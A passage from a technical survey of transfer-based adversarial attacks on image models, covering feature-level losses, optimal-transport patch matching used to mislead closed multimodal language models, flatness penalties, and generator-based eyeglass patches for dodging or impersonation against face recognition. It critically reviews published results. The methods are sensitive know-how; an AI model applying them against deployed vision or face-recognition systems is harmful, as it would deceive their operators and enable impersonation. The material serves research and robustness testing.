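The two older feature losses beat cross-entropy on VGG-16 but not on the vision transformer, so measuring distance inside the network is not an advantage in itself. The last two attacks do far better. Pixel2Feature perturbs the features several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the perturbed features. The feature-driven attack is designed to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other models share. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of weights matters most, which is plausible, although these attacks differ in other ways.

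### Reducing the spread of a feature map

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, proposed a loss that needs no label and no reference image. The attack lowers the standard deviation of all the values in one layer's feature map:

L(x′) = std(f(x′))

They compare this to lowering the contrast of a photograph until nobody can make out the objects in it.

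Suppose a layer has four features with values 4, 1, 1 and 2, whose mean is 2. The gradient of the standard deviation is proportional to each value's distance from the mean, so the attack lowers the first feature, raises the second and third, and leaves the fourth unchanged. Moving each value a tenth of the way to the mean gives 3.8, 1.1, 1.1 and 2. If the true class has weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, its logit falls from 5 to 4.8. In general, the change in the logit is proportional to −Cov(w, f)/std(f), where w is the class's weight vector. The change is negative whenever the class gives large weights to the large features, which is normally true of a class the model has recognised.

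This argument has two gaps. Lowering the true class's logit may not change the label, because a rival class that relies on the same features also loses score. The derivation also assumes that the features feed directly into the output, but the attack works on a middle layer with many layers above it.

The experiments used VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 classifiers as surrogates, and object detectors and segmentation models as victims. Detection scores run from 0 to 100, and a lower score means a stronger attack. Dispersion reduction, always run for 100 steps, brought the average detection score down to 12.8. The best alternative, cross-entropy with momentum, resizing and smoothing, averaged 14.7 over its 100-step runs. Lu and colleagues give 16.7 for the alternative because they also count its 20-step runs, which widens the lead from 1.9 points to 3.9. For segmentation, counting only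 the 100-step runs reduces the lead from 5.9 points to about 3. Dispersion reduction still had the lowest score in 36 of the 42 comparisons.

After dispersion reduction on VGG-16, 23% of 100 images kept their original top label on Google Cloud Vision's labelling service, compared with 39% after cross-entropy with momentum and resizing.

### Pulling features towards a target image

A targeted attack on an encoder needs something to aim at, and a second image can take the place of the target class. The attack lowers the distance between the features u of the altered image and the features v of the target image. Early versions used Euclidean distance. Recent ones mostly use cosine similarity:

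L = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine loss on class weights in Weng and colleagues' experiments has the same form, with a class's weight vector in place of v.

Suppose the altered image has features (4, 3, 0) and the target image has (0, 3, 4). Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 9, so the cosine is 9/25 = 0.36 and the loss is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The loss falls fastest in the direction (−0.058, 0.077, 0.160). The attack therefore raises the second feature, even though it already equals the target's, because the loss depends only on the proportions between features. Minimizing Euclidean distance would leave that feature unchanged. If the attack reaches (2, 3, 2), the cosine is 0.82 and the loss is 0.18.

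*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies this loss to the global feature vector of CLIP encoders. It follows an earlier finding that matching an image to another image transfers better than matching it to text.

### Matching patches by optimal transport

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a feature vector for each, along with one global vector for the whole image. Encoders may condense the same patches into a global vector differently, and a perturbation can exploit one encoder's method without making any detail of the image resemble the target. Matching many local features makes this harder. Multimodal language models also commonly receive a set of visual tokens from their encoder, so a perturbation that changes only the global vector may not affect the language model's input.

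To compare two sets of patches, the attack has to decide which patch corresponds to which. Optimal transport solves this as a problem of moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. *OT-Attack* (2023) had already used it in transfer attacks on vision-language models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, published the most developed version in October 2026. They first group each image's patch features into K = 10 clusters, because neighbouring patches are often redundant. The cost of matching cluster i of the altered image with cluster j of the target image is one minus their cosine similarity, cᵢⱼ. The transport plan P then solves

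minimise Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ, where every row and every column of P sums to 1/K

Take two clusters per image, with these costs:

| | Target cluster 1 | Target cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered cluster 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Altered cluster 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Transport has to use both target clusters. If each altered cluster were instead matched to its nearest counterpart, both would be matched to target cluster 1, and the attack would ignore the other half of the target image. Pairing 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 gives an average distance of (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4, and the opposite pairing gives 0.6, so the transport plan uses the first.

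The attack computes the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds a term that spreads the plan out slightly. At the paper's setting of 0.1, 88% of the mass follows the lower-cost pairing and the loss is 0.42. The attack then holds the plan fixed while it computes the gradient, so the local loss is a weighted sum of cosine losses between clusters, with weights given by the plan.

The 2025 version required every cluster to carry its full share of 1/K, which can force a patch of background to match something in the target image even if nothing there resembles it. The 2026 version lets clusters carry more or less, at a penalty. The penalty for each altered cluster is proportional to its best cosine similarity with any target cluster, so poorly matched clusters can drop out with a smaller penalty. In the example, the best similarities are 0.8 and 0.7, and a base penalty of 0.2 becomes 0.213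 for the first cluster and 0.187 for the second. The final loss is the global cosine loss plus twice the local one, summed over five surrogates with weights that change during the attack.

The paper also proves that transport gives a better step on the victim than matching every cluster equally with every other. The proof assumes that gradients from correct pairs help more on the victim than gradients from wrong pairs, which is much of what a tester would want to know. Jia and colleagues state that the proof does not establish this for any real closed model or show that the full attack improves.

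### Evidence from the ablations

Jia and colleagues removed one component at a time and attacked six commercial multimodal models with 100 pairs of images. Each attacked model described both the altered image and the target image, and another model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a rating of at least 0.5 as a success.

| Version | Average success |
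|---|---|
| Full attack | 85.5% |
| Every cluster must carry its full share | 81.2% |
| Equal weights for the surrogates | 80.0% |
| Global vector only | 69.2% |
| No changes of brightness and colour during the attack | 67.5% |

Adding local features to the global vector raised success by 16.3 points and helped on all six models. This is good evidence for using patches but weaker evidence for optimal transport, since no version matched the same clusters by a simpler method such as nearest neighbour. The experiments also do not include the equal matching in the theorem.

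Success was 4.3 points higher with the flexible penalties, a difference of 26 outcomes in 600. On three of the models, Jia and colleagues also tried penalties that ignored similarity, and success was 82.0%, no better than the 82.3% with fixed shares. Any benefit must therefore come from adapting the penalties to each cluster. But changing other settings affected the results by similar amounts. Using 8 clusters instead of 10 lowered the average to 79.3%, and going from 300 to 400 steps lowered it to 82.5%. Jia and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the strength of the penalties by success on these same victims, which favours the full attack over the versions they compared it with.

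On 1,000 pairs, the full attack averaged 75.0% on the six commercial models, compared with 58.9% for the strongest earlier attack. On five newer models, the averages were 66.7% and 45.2%. The two earlier attacks tested on both sets also scored about 10 points lower on the larger set, so the 100 pairs in the ablations were evidently easier than average. The full attack's leads also come partly from its changes to brightness and colour, which contributed more than patch matching in the ablation.

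The larger test suggests a smaller benefit from patches as well. The 2025 attack, which has both a global and a local loss, reached 39.7% on the commercial models, compared with 34.8% for an earlier attack that relies on global features.

### Surrogates trained with other objectives

Feature losses let a tester use almost any encoder as a surrogate, but encoders learn different features depending on how they were trained. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared four training objectives:

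- Supervised learning predicts labels.
- Contrastive learning gives similar features to two altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling fills in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models remove noise.

Each encoder was given a linear classifier and attacked with the same cross-entropy loss. Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that had all been trained on labels, but poorly between encoders with different training objectives, even when both were ResNet-50s.

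A second experiment varied the attack's loss instead. Raising the contrastive loss on a ResNet-18 had little effect on its cross-entropy, and vice versa, whether the network was trained with supervised or contrastive learning.

Li and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, which are patterns that look like noise to people but predict the label under one kind of training. They built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained only the patterns an ordinary supervised model uses, and trained encoders on it with all four objectives. The worst of the four reached 31% of its accuracy on natural images. When the patterns came from an adversarially trained model, the figure was 79%.

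The attacks used a budget of only 4 levels and a suite designed to measure white-box robustness, so the barrier may be smaller in practice than these results suggest. One attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark trains a generator on features from two self-supervised transformers, one of them a masked-image model. With the usual budget of 16 levels, it misled VGG-16 on 90.3% of images and a vision transformer classifier on 56.3%. Training objectives matter, but a larger perturbation and a different attack can overcome much of the difference they make.

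A tester who knows how the victim's encoder was trained should choose a surrogate trained in a similar way, even if its architecture is different. If the training is unknown, several surrogates trained with different objectives are safer than several with different architectures but the same objective. In their 2026 attack, Jia and colleagues combined three CLIP encoders with DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, and the small multimodal model InternVL3-1B, but they did not test how much this variety contributes.

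### What feature losses cost

The tester has to choose a layer, and a poor choice weakens the attack. Lu and colleagues found that attacking middle layers of VGG-16 did more damage than attacking early or late ones. They compared the layers on four models that later served as victims, which a tester cannot do when the victim is unseen. However, the standard deviation fell most during the attack in the layers that worked best, and a tester can measure that drop on the surrogate.

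Targeted attacks also need target images, and a single photograph may represent its class poorly. Gu and colleagues report that the early Euclidean attack was sensitive to the choice of image and hard to scale to large models and datasets. Later attacks trained small networks to use a layer's features to estimate the probability that an image belongs to a given class, then raised that probability. This removes the dependence on one image but requires labelled data. Similarity between the starting and target images seems to matter little. In the 2026 experiments on commercial models, the average CLIP similarity was 0.475 for successful pairs and 0.466 for failed ones.

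The extra computation depends mostly on what is used with the loss. Dispersion reduction needs one gradient per step and can skip the layers above the chosen one. The 2026 attack runs for 300 steps with five altered copies of the image and five encoders, so it needs 7,500 gradients per image. It also clusters the patches of both images each time. A logit attack with one surrogate needs 300 gradients.

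Feature losses give less control over the answer than losses on class scores. Pushing features away or reducing their spread cannot select a particular wrong label. Pulling them towards those of a photograph of a dog may produce "a dog", the name of a breed or a description of a lawn, and the threshold of 0.5 accepts descriptions of the same subject with details missing. The tester also cannot tell from the distance whether the attack has succeeded, even on the surrogate. If the test requires one particular class and labelled images are available, the tester can train a linear classifier on the encoder, as Li and colleagues did, and use a loss on class scores.

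## Penalties that favour flat regions of the loss

The losses described so far depend only on the surrogate's output for the altered image. An attack can also take nearby images into account by favouring a flat maximum, where the loss stays high if the perturbation changes slightly. A sharp peak may give a higher loss on the surrogate, but the victim's loss may peak in a slightly different place, so an image at the surrogate's peak can miss the victim's.

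Suppose a perturbation is a single number d and the surrogate's loss has two peaks. At d = 2 the loss is 10, and it falls by 10 for every unit of distance from the peak. At d = 7 the loss is 8, but it falls by only 0.5 per unit. The victim's loss has the same shape but lies 0.8 units further to the right. The victim's loss is then 2 at the first point and 7.6 at the second. If the victim errs whenever its loss exceeds 5, only the second perturbation transfers, yet an attack that maximises the surrogate's loss would choose the first. Three other objectives would choose correctly:

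| Quantity the attack maximises | Sharp peak | Flat peak |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the point | 10 | 8 |
| Average loss within 1 unit | 5 | 7.75 |
| Lowest loss within 1 unit | 0 | 7.5 |
| Loss minus half the steepest slope within 1 unit | 5 | 7.75 |

The example assumes, by analogy, that changing the model has much the same effect as moving the image a little, but this has not been established. The loss in the flat region must also be high, as *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out. A region where the loss is 3 everywhere would be perfectly flat but useless for the attack.

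### Averaging over noisy copies

Noise averaging, which Wu and colleagues used to show that noise in the surrogate's gradient harms transfer, is the oldest of these methods. The attack maximises the average loss over random noise ξ:

L_σ(x′) = average over ξ of L(x′ + ξ), where each entry of ξ has standard deviation σ

At each step, the attack averages the gradient over 20 copies of x′, each with fresh noise, and then takes an ordinary sign step. For small noise with variance σ², the average loss is approximately L(x′) + (σ²/2) · Σᵢ ∂²L/∂x′ᵢ². The second derivatives are negative at a peak, and more negative at a sharper one, so averaging penalises sharpness.

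Because averaging uses extra gradients, Wu and colleagues also compared the two attacks on ImageNet with 100 gradients per image for each. The plain attack took 100 steps of one level, and the averaged attack took five steps of five levels. Against ResNet-152, averaging raised the transfer rate of examples made on DenseNet-121 from 50.1% to 80.6%, and of those made on VGG-13 from 14.3% to 33.5%. It helped on all 20 pairs of models. Taking more steps does not seem to have hurt the plain attack, which did better with 100 steps than with five on both pairs where the paper gives both figures.

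### Searching for the worst nearby image

An average can stay high even if the loss collapses in a few directions. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, therefore maximise the lowest loss nearby:

maximise over x′: the minimum of L(x′ + n) over all n with entries of at most r levels

The reverse adversarial perturbation, n, works against the attack. With r = 16, each step of the attack goes as follows:

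1. Start from n = 0.
2. Take eight steps of two levels that each change n so as to lower the loss at x′ + n.
3. Compute the gradient at x′ + n, usually through a randomly resized copy.
4. Move x′ in the direction that raises the loss, clip it to the perturbation budget and discard n.

For a targeted attack, steps 2 and 4 swap directions. In early experiments, the method at first lagged behind the ordinary attack. Qin and colleagues suggest that looking for a flat region is wasteful before the attack has much effect even on the surrogate. They therefore added a late start, which skips the reverse perturbation for the first 100 of 400 steps.

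In their targeted experiments, they added the method to the logit loss with momentum, resizing and smoothing. These were the transfer rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Victim | Logit loss | With reverse perturbation | With a late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 74.9% | 78.2% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 62.8% | 72.9% | 81.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 10.9% | 28.3% | 33.2% |

Both attacks run for 400 steps in this comparison, although the reverse perturbation needs about seven times as many gradients. More steps would probably not have closed the gap, because after 300 steps in Zhao and colleagues' re-test, the logit loss was already within 2.5 points of the rates it reaches here after 400. The gain also appeared on Google Cloud Vision, which returned the target class among its labels for 342 of 500 images with the reverse perturbation and a late start, and for 232 without them.

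### Penalising the gradient

Where the loss is flat its gradient is small, so an attack can penalise the gradient's length instead. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, start from the objective

L(x′) − λ · (the largest value of ‖∇L(z)‖₂ over images z near x′)

Finding the steepest point would need a search of its own, so they use a random nearby image z for both terms. Differentiating the length of the gradient still requires second derivatives. To avoid these, the attack computes the gradient g at z, moves a short distance α against g, and computes a second gradient g* there. The difference between the two gradients approximates the second derivatives in that direction, and the gradient of the whole objective becomes

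(1 − δ) · g + δ · g*, where δ = λ/α

The published attack samples 20 images within 48 levels of x′, sets δ to 0.5, averages the results and takes a sign step with momentum. The second gradient comes from a point where the loss is slightly lower, so each sample resembles a one-step version of the worst-case search.

A test without momentum compared the approximation with exact second derivatives, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as one of the victims. The transfer rate was 27.8% without the penalty, 39.2% with the exact version and 37.9% with the approximation. Attacking 1,000 images took 52 seconds without the penalty, 470 with the exact version and 96 with the approximation. The penalised versions also computed their gradients at a random nearby image, so some of the improvement may come from this noise rather than the penalty.

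Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) combine the three ideas in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*. Their attack maximises the mean loss over 20 nearby points minus λ times the standard deviation of the loss, after moving each point slightly in a direction that should lower this objective. It chooses that direction using gradients from earlier steps, so the move requires no extra computation. They show that the objective reduces to the worst-case search when there is only one point and the search covers the whole neighbourhood. It reduces to the gradient penalty when the points are not moved and the neighbourhood is small, because the standard deviation of the loss is then approximately r/√3 times the length of the gradient if every pixel value varies uniformly by up to r.

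Qiu and colleagues give the penalty on the spread hardly any weight. They set λ to the step size divided by the number of steps, which is about 0.0006 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Their attack is therefore close to noise averaging over points that have moved slightly downhill.

The two papers tested some of the same attacks with Inception-v3 as surrogate, which allows a check on their baselines:

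| Attack | Inception-v4, as measured by Ge / Qiu | Adversarially trained Inception-v3, as measured by Ge / Qiu |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 51.0% / – | 22.6% / – |
| Reverse perturbation | 84.5% / 74.2% | 56.9% / 16.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 90.6% / 90.6% | 64.6% / 65.0% |
| Mean minus spread | – / 91.2% | – / 71.1% |

The two papers' figures for the gradient penalty agree closely, but those for the reverse perturbation on the adversarially trained model differ by 40 points. Of the reverse perturbation settings that both papers list, only the step size differs, at 2 levels in one and 1.6 in the other, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap. The gradient penalty beats the reverse perturbation in both papers and uses far fewer gradients, but the size of its lead on defended models is very uncertain.

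### Penalising interactions between pixels

A perturbation can also be fragile because it works only as a whole. In 2021, Wang, Ren and colleagues reported that perturbations whose parts interact strongly transfer less well, and they proposed a penalty on this interaction.

Suppose an attack can change two pixels. Its score is 1 with neither changed, 2 with only the first changed, 3 with only the second changed and 7 with both changed. Alone, the changes add 1 and 2 to the score, but together they add 6. The interaction is the extra 3, or 7 − 2 − 3 + 1. If another model responds differently to one of the pixels, the attack may lose the interaction as well as that pixel's own contribution.

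An image has billions of pixel pairs, but the average interaction over all of them has a shorter form. Let v(S) be the score when only the pixels in S keep their changes, and let n be the number of pixels. The average is then

1/(n − 1) · average over pixels a of [v(all) − v(all except a) − v(a alone) + v(none)]

The attack maximises the usual loss minus λ times this quantity. At each step, it can compute the bracket for a few sampled pixels, or for sampled blocks of pixels treated as units. The last term doesn't depend on the perturbation, so each sampled unit requires two gradients in addition to the one for the full perturbation.

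The penalty on interactions between pixels is related to flatness through second derivatives. If the score v is a quadratic function of the perturbation δ, the interaction between pixels a and b is δₐ · δ_b · ∂²v/∂xₐ∂x_b. The penalty therefore acts on second derivatives that involve two different pixels, while noise averaging acts on those that involve the same pixel twice.

### Bounds from gradient alignment and smoothness

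These methods came from an analogy with training, where networks whose loss is flat around their final weights often generalise better. Ge et al. and Qiu et al. both acknowledge that they have no theory linking flatness to transfer.

An earlier result concerns the smoothness of the models. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025), Yang and colleagues were the first, in 2021, to derive a lower bound on transfer from model smoothness and the similarity of the models' gradients. A simplified version shows why both matter. Let g be the victim's gradient at the unaltered image, θ the angle between g and the perturbation δ, and β the largest curvature of the victim's loss. The perturbation then raises the victim's loss by at least

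‖g‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos θ − (β/2) · ‖δ‖²

With ‖g‖ = 2, ‖δ‖ = 1 and cos θ = 0.5, the guaranteed rise is 0.5 if β = 1. If β = 3, the expression is −0.5, so no rise is guaranteed. Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that the gradients of different ImageNet models are nearly orthogonal to one another. With cos θ = 0.05, no rise is guaranteed even if β = 1. This kind of bound helps explain which properties help, but it can't be used to predict a transfer rate.

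It also isn't directly about flat maxima, because β describes the victim's whole loss surface, not the surrogate's loss around one perturbation. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* argues that a model's smoothness and the flatness of its maxima are connected.

### Does flatness explain transfer?

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, dispute the idea that flatter examples necessarily transfer better. They bound the squared difference between the victim's loss and the surrogate's loss on the altered image, averaged over images. Apart from constants, their bound is the sum of three terms:

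- how much the two models' losses, and the gradients of those losses, differ on the unaltered image
- ‖δ‖² times the squared length of the surrogate's gradient at the altered image
- ‖δ‖² times the sum of the absolute second derivatives there, one for each pixel value

A small gradient makes only the second term small. The paper's example is sin(x²), which has zero slope at x ≈ 1.25 but a second derivative of about −6.3 there, so an attack that checked only the slope would accept a sharp peak.

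The proof assumes that natural images have a bounded probability density whose gradient is also bounded, that the altered image is less probable than the original, that the surrogate's loss on the altered image is at least as high as the victim's, and that the surrogate is a ResNet-like network with ReLU activations. It also requires ‖δ‖² to be small, which is hard to reconcile with the usual budget. If all 150,528 values of an image change by 16 levels, ‖δ‖² is about 590 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

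The theorem shows that a small gradient at one point is not enough to keep the bound low. But even where the bound holds, it is only an upper limit, so a larger bound does not mean that the actual difference is larger. The theorem therefore can't show that a flat example with large second derivatives transfers badly.

Much of the disagreement is also about what flatness means. Every smooth maximum has a gradient of zero, so the gradient at a single point cannot distinguish a flat peak from a sharp one. The worst-case search and noise averaging avoid this problem by examining a neighbourhood. Fan and colleagues describe the gradient penalty as acting only at the altered image, but the attack by Ge and colleagues samples points up to 48 levels away. Fan and colleagues' own attack is very similar, maximising the loss at the altered image and penalising the average gradient length at ten random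 points within 16 levels.

That attack transfers well. Its adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-50 had success rates of 93.5% on the vision transformer ViT and 91.0% on Swin, compared with 62.6% and 60.8% for the reverse perturbation. The experiments did not include the gradient penalty of Ge and colleagues, which would have been the most informative comparison. They also did not compare examples with equal gradients but different second derivatives, so they did not test the theorem's main point.

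Fan and colleagues note that the original analogy is also in doubt. Other researchers have constructed networks that generalise well from sharp minima, and have found only a weak correlation between flatness and generalisation in large networks. The transfer results do not depend on the analogy, but it is not a reliable explanation for them.

### The 2025 bound for several surrogates

In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on the reverse perturbation, reached a conclusion more favourable to flatness. They treat the surrogates as a sample from one distribution of models and the victim as a draw from another. The expected failure rate on victims is then at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the attack's failures on the surrogates and how much these worsen at the least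 favourable nearby image. The second depends on how much the two distributions differ in ways that matter to an attack.

Flatness therefore helps, but it can't make up for surrogates that are unlike the victim. The practical advice is to use diverse surrogates and find a region that is flat for all of them. The attack built on this theory computes a separate reverse perturbation for each surrogate.

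The bound requires a single architecture general enough to represent every model under consideration, so that each distribution of models becomes a distribution over its weights. The bound also holds only on average over possible victims and gives no guarantee for a particular one. A tester who knows nothing about the victim cannot measure how much the victim's distribution differs from the surrogates'.

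The number of surrogates matters as well. The paper starts from a standard theorem in learning theory, in which the gap between the average loss on a sample and the expected loss is at most

√((KL + log(n/p)) / (2(n − 1)))

with probability 1 − p. Here n is the sample size and KL is a non-negative penalty for fitting the sample. For a loss between 0 and 1 and p = 0.05, the gap can be 0.76 with five models, even if KL is zero, and 0.20 with 100. Attacks rarely use more than a handful of surrogates, and testers pick them from public collections instead of drawing them at random. A guarantee of this type is too loose to certify an attack in practice.

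*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* separates the transfer error of an ensemble into the example's strength against the surrogates and the diversity of the surrogates' predictions, and finds that it is difficult to maximise both at once.

### Letting the surrogate resist

The reverse perturbation tests an example against nearby images. An attack published in August 2026 tests it against nearby versions of the surrogate. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, let the perturbation and the surrogate's weights change together. The perturbation φ raises the loss L(x + φ), while the weights move to lower

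L(x + φ) + τ · L(x)

The second term keeps the surrogate accurate on the unaltered image. This is the minimax part. The bilevel part is an outer loop that chooses the starting perturbation. After several inner steps, it measures the loss on a second model and adjusts the starting perturbation to raise that loss. The attack restores the original weights before each round and finishes with ten ordinary steps from the learned starting perturbation.

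Because the learned start takes extra steps, Liu and colleagues also gave the plain attack more steps. The average success rates on ten victim models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, were as follows.

| Total steps | Plain attack | Bilevel-minimax attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.4% | – |
| 20 | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| 40 | 13.7% | 18.6% |

More steps barely helped the plain attack, so they cannot explain the improvement of three to five points. The second model might explain part of it, since it was an Inception-v3 and four of the ten victims belong to the Inception family. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues replaced it with versions of the ResNet-50 with randomly sampled weights, and the average across the ten victims was 18.9%. But MobileNet alone accounted for nearly half of the gain over the plain ten-step attack, rising from 36.6% to 63.2%. The average of the other nine rose from 10.8%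 to 14.0%.

They also compared attacks by the number of backward passes, roughly the number of gradients. With 40 passes, the reverse perturbation averaged 5.4%, less than the plain attack's 8.0%, while the bilevel attack reached 15.0%. With 400 passes, the reverse perturbation reached 9.7%. The original experiments used about 2,800 gradients per image, so this result shows mainly that the worst-case search does badly with few gradients. Counting passes also understates the time and memory the bilevel attack needs. With 40 passes, it took about 1.5 times as long as the plain attack and needed about 2.5 times the memory.

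### Costs and signs of over-regularising

The following gradient counts come from the published settings.

| Method | Gradients per step | Steps | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Noise averaging | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Mean minus spread | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Gradient penalty (Ge) | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Gradient penalty (Fan) | 21 | 20 | 420 |
| Reverse perturbation, late start | 1, then 9 | 400 | about 2,800 |

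Running time is not proportional to these counts, because a graphics card can process 20 noisy copies at once, while the steps of the worst-case search must run one after another.

Too strong a penalty leads the attack to a region where the loss is flat but low. In the example with two peaks, suppose the loss also has a flat stretch at 3. If the weight on the slope exceeds 10, this stretch scores higher than the flat peak at 8, even though no perturbation there fools the victim.

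In experiments, transfer rises with the strength of the penalty and then falls. Noise averaging works best with noise of about 15 levels for a ResNet-18 surrogate and 20 for a DenseNet-161. With the gradient penalty, transfer peaked when the two gradients had equal weight. In the attack by Qiu and colleagues, transfer fell sharply once the downhill move reached about 3 levels. Starting the penalty too early can also reduce transfer. When Qin and colleagues added the reverse perturbation to an attack that also mixes in other images, targeted transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 fell from 91.4% to 89.4%, but with a late start it rose to 93.6%.

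White-box success is a poor warning sign, because most of these attacks fool the surrogate on at least 99% of images whether or not they transfer. The loss at the altered image is more informative. A stronger penalty does not help the attack if it lowers this loss without raising the average or minimum loss around the image.

The best radius also depends on the victim. With the gradient penalty, transfer to ordinary models peaked at a radius of 48 levels, while transfer to adversarially trained models was still rising at that radius. Beyond 72 levels, transfer fell on all seven victims. A tester who tunes the radius on an undefended practice victim may therefore set it too low for a defended one.

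## Keeping the perturbation on a manifold of natural images

Natural images are assumed to lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Like a flatness penalty, staying near this manifold can help an attack avoid perturbations that work only on the surrogate. Classifiers are trained on natural images, so they may agree near the manifold and differ elsewhere. If so, perturbations that stay on it should transfer better. Face recognition experiments give this some support, but other evidence suggests that leaving the manifold can help transfer too.

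### Two meanings of "manifold regularisation"

The older meaning concerns how a model is trained. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to Belkin and colleagues, who penalised models whose output f changes quickly along the data. For N training samples, the penalty is

(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

where the weight Lᵢⱼ is large if the two samples are similar. Two images with outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 add 0.144 to the sum if their weight is 0.9, but only 0.0016 if it is 0.01. The penalty therefore falls mainly on models that treat similar images differently.

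Jin and Rinard turned this into a defence. Training images lie too far apart for the original penalty to be useful, so they compared random points close to each image. Under attack with a budget of 8 levels, their network classified 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 21% of the images, they proved that no perturbation within the budget would cause an error. *Manifold Attack* (Tran, Ngole Mboula and Starck, 2020) also describes a defence, despite its title. The method blends training images into synthetic samples that distort the model's internal representation as much as possible, then trains the model on them.

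In a transfer attack, by contrast, manifold regularisation constrains the altered image and leaves the model's weights alone.

### Searching a face generator instead of pixels

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) developed the attack version. A face recognition model f turns each photograph into a feature vector, and the distance between photographs x and x_t is D = ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖². A dodging attack raises D between two photographs of the same person, so it is untargeted. An impersonation attack lowers D between a photograph of the attacker and one of someone else, who takes the role of the target class. The attack changes only a patch, such as the area of an eyeglass frame, but can change it completely, so the result is plainly visible.

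Instead of adjusting the patch's pixels, the attack adjusts the latent vector s of a generator h, a network that turns such vectors into pictures of faces:

maximise over s: L(x, x_t)

subject to x ⊙ (1 − M) = x₀ ⊙ (1 − M) and x ⊙ M = h(s) ⊙ M

Here x₀ is the original photograph, M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The first constraint keeps the original pixels outside the patch, and the second fills the patch with the same area of the generated face. L is D for dodging and −D for impersonation.

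Gu and colleagues list this method among those that change the loss, although it adds no penalty. The constraint is equivalent to a penalty of zero on every patch the generator can produce and an infinite penalty on all others. It also changes the gradient. Suppose a generator sets two pixels to the value of its single latent number, and the loss gradient at those pixels is (3, −1). A pixel attack would raise the first and lower the second. By the chain rule, the gradient on the latent number is 3 − 1 = 2, so the generator-based attack raises both. It keeps the part of the gradient that changes both pixels equally, (1, 1), and discards the rest, (2, −2). If the discarded part reflects peculiarities of the surrogate, transfer should improve.

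### Results on face recognition

Xiao and colleagues tested three face recognition models, ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, with 400 pairs of photographs for each type of attack. The generator was StyleGAN2, trained on faces. The pixel attack used momentum, resizing and smoothing. These are the transfer rates for eyeglass-frame patches on high-quality photographs. The last column is the success rate of pasting in the other person's eye region without optimisation.

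| Surrogate and victim | Dodging, pixels | Dodging, generator | Impersonation, pixels | Impersonation, generator | Impersonation, pasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace to CosFace | 29.8% | 61.0% | 49.8% | 58.3% | 37.0% |
| ArcFace to FaceNet | 70.5% | 93.8% | 34.3% | 46.3% | 30.0% |
| CosFace to ArcFace | 0.3% | 53.8% | 52.5% | 65.8% | 47.3% |
| CosFace to FaceNet | 49.3% | 95.5% | 41.8% | 52.5% | 30.0% |
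| FaceNet to ArcFace | 0.3% | 35.8% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 47.3% |
| FaceNet to CosFace | 15.3% | 34.8% | 33.0% | 24.5% | 37.0% |

The generator helps a great deal in dodging and moderately in impersonation, except when FaceNet is the surrogate. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their attack clearly beats pasting, but it does worse than pasting when FaceNet is the surrogate. The generator-based attack also beat the pixel attack in nearly all tests on two commercial face-comparison services.

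The impersonation figures for the pixel attack come from its better version, which starts from the other person's face. When the attack started from the original face, transfer from ArcFace to CosFace was only 36.8%, although both versions had a white-box success rate of 100%. Xiao and colleagues take this sensitivity to the starting point as a sign of overfitting.

In the dodging tests, both attacks could change the patch by up to 255 levels, so a larger pixel budget does not explain the generator's gains. A lower limit might have improved the pixel attack's results, though, because in impersonation its transfer peaked at a limit of about 40 levels and fell at higher limits. The impersonation tests used this best limit for the pixel attack, so they are more convincing evidence for the generator, even though the gains are smaller.

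### Capacity and regularity

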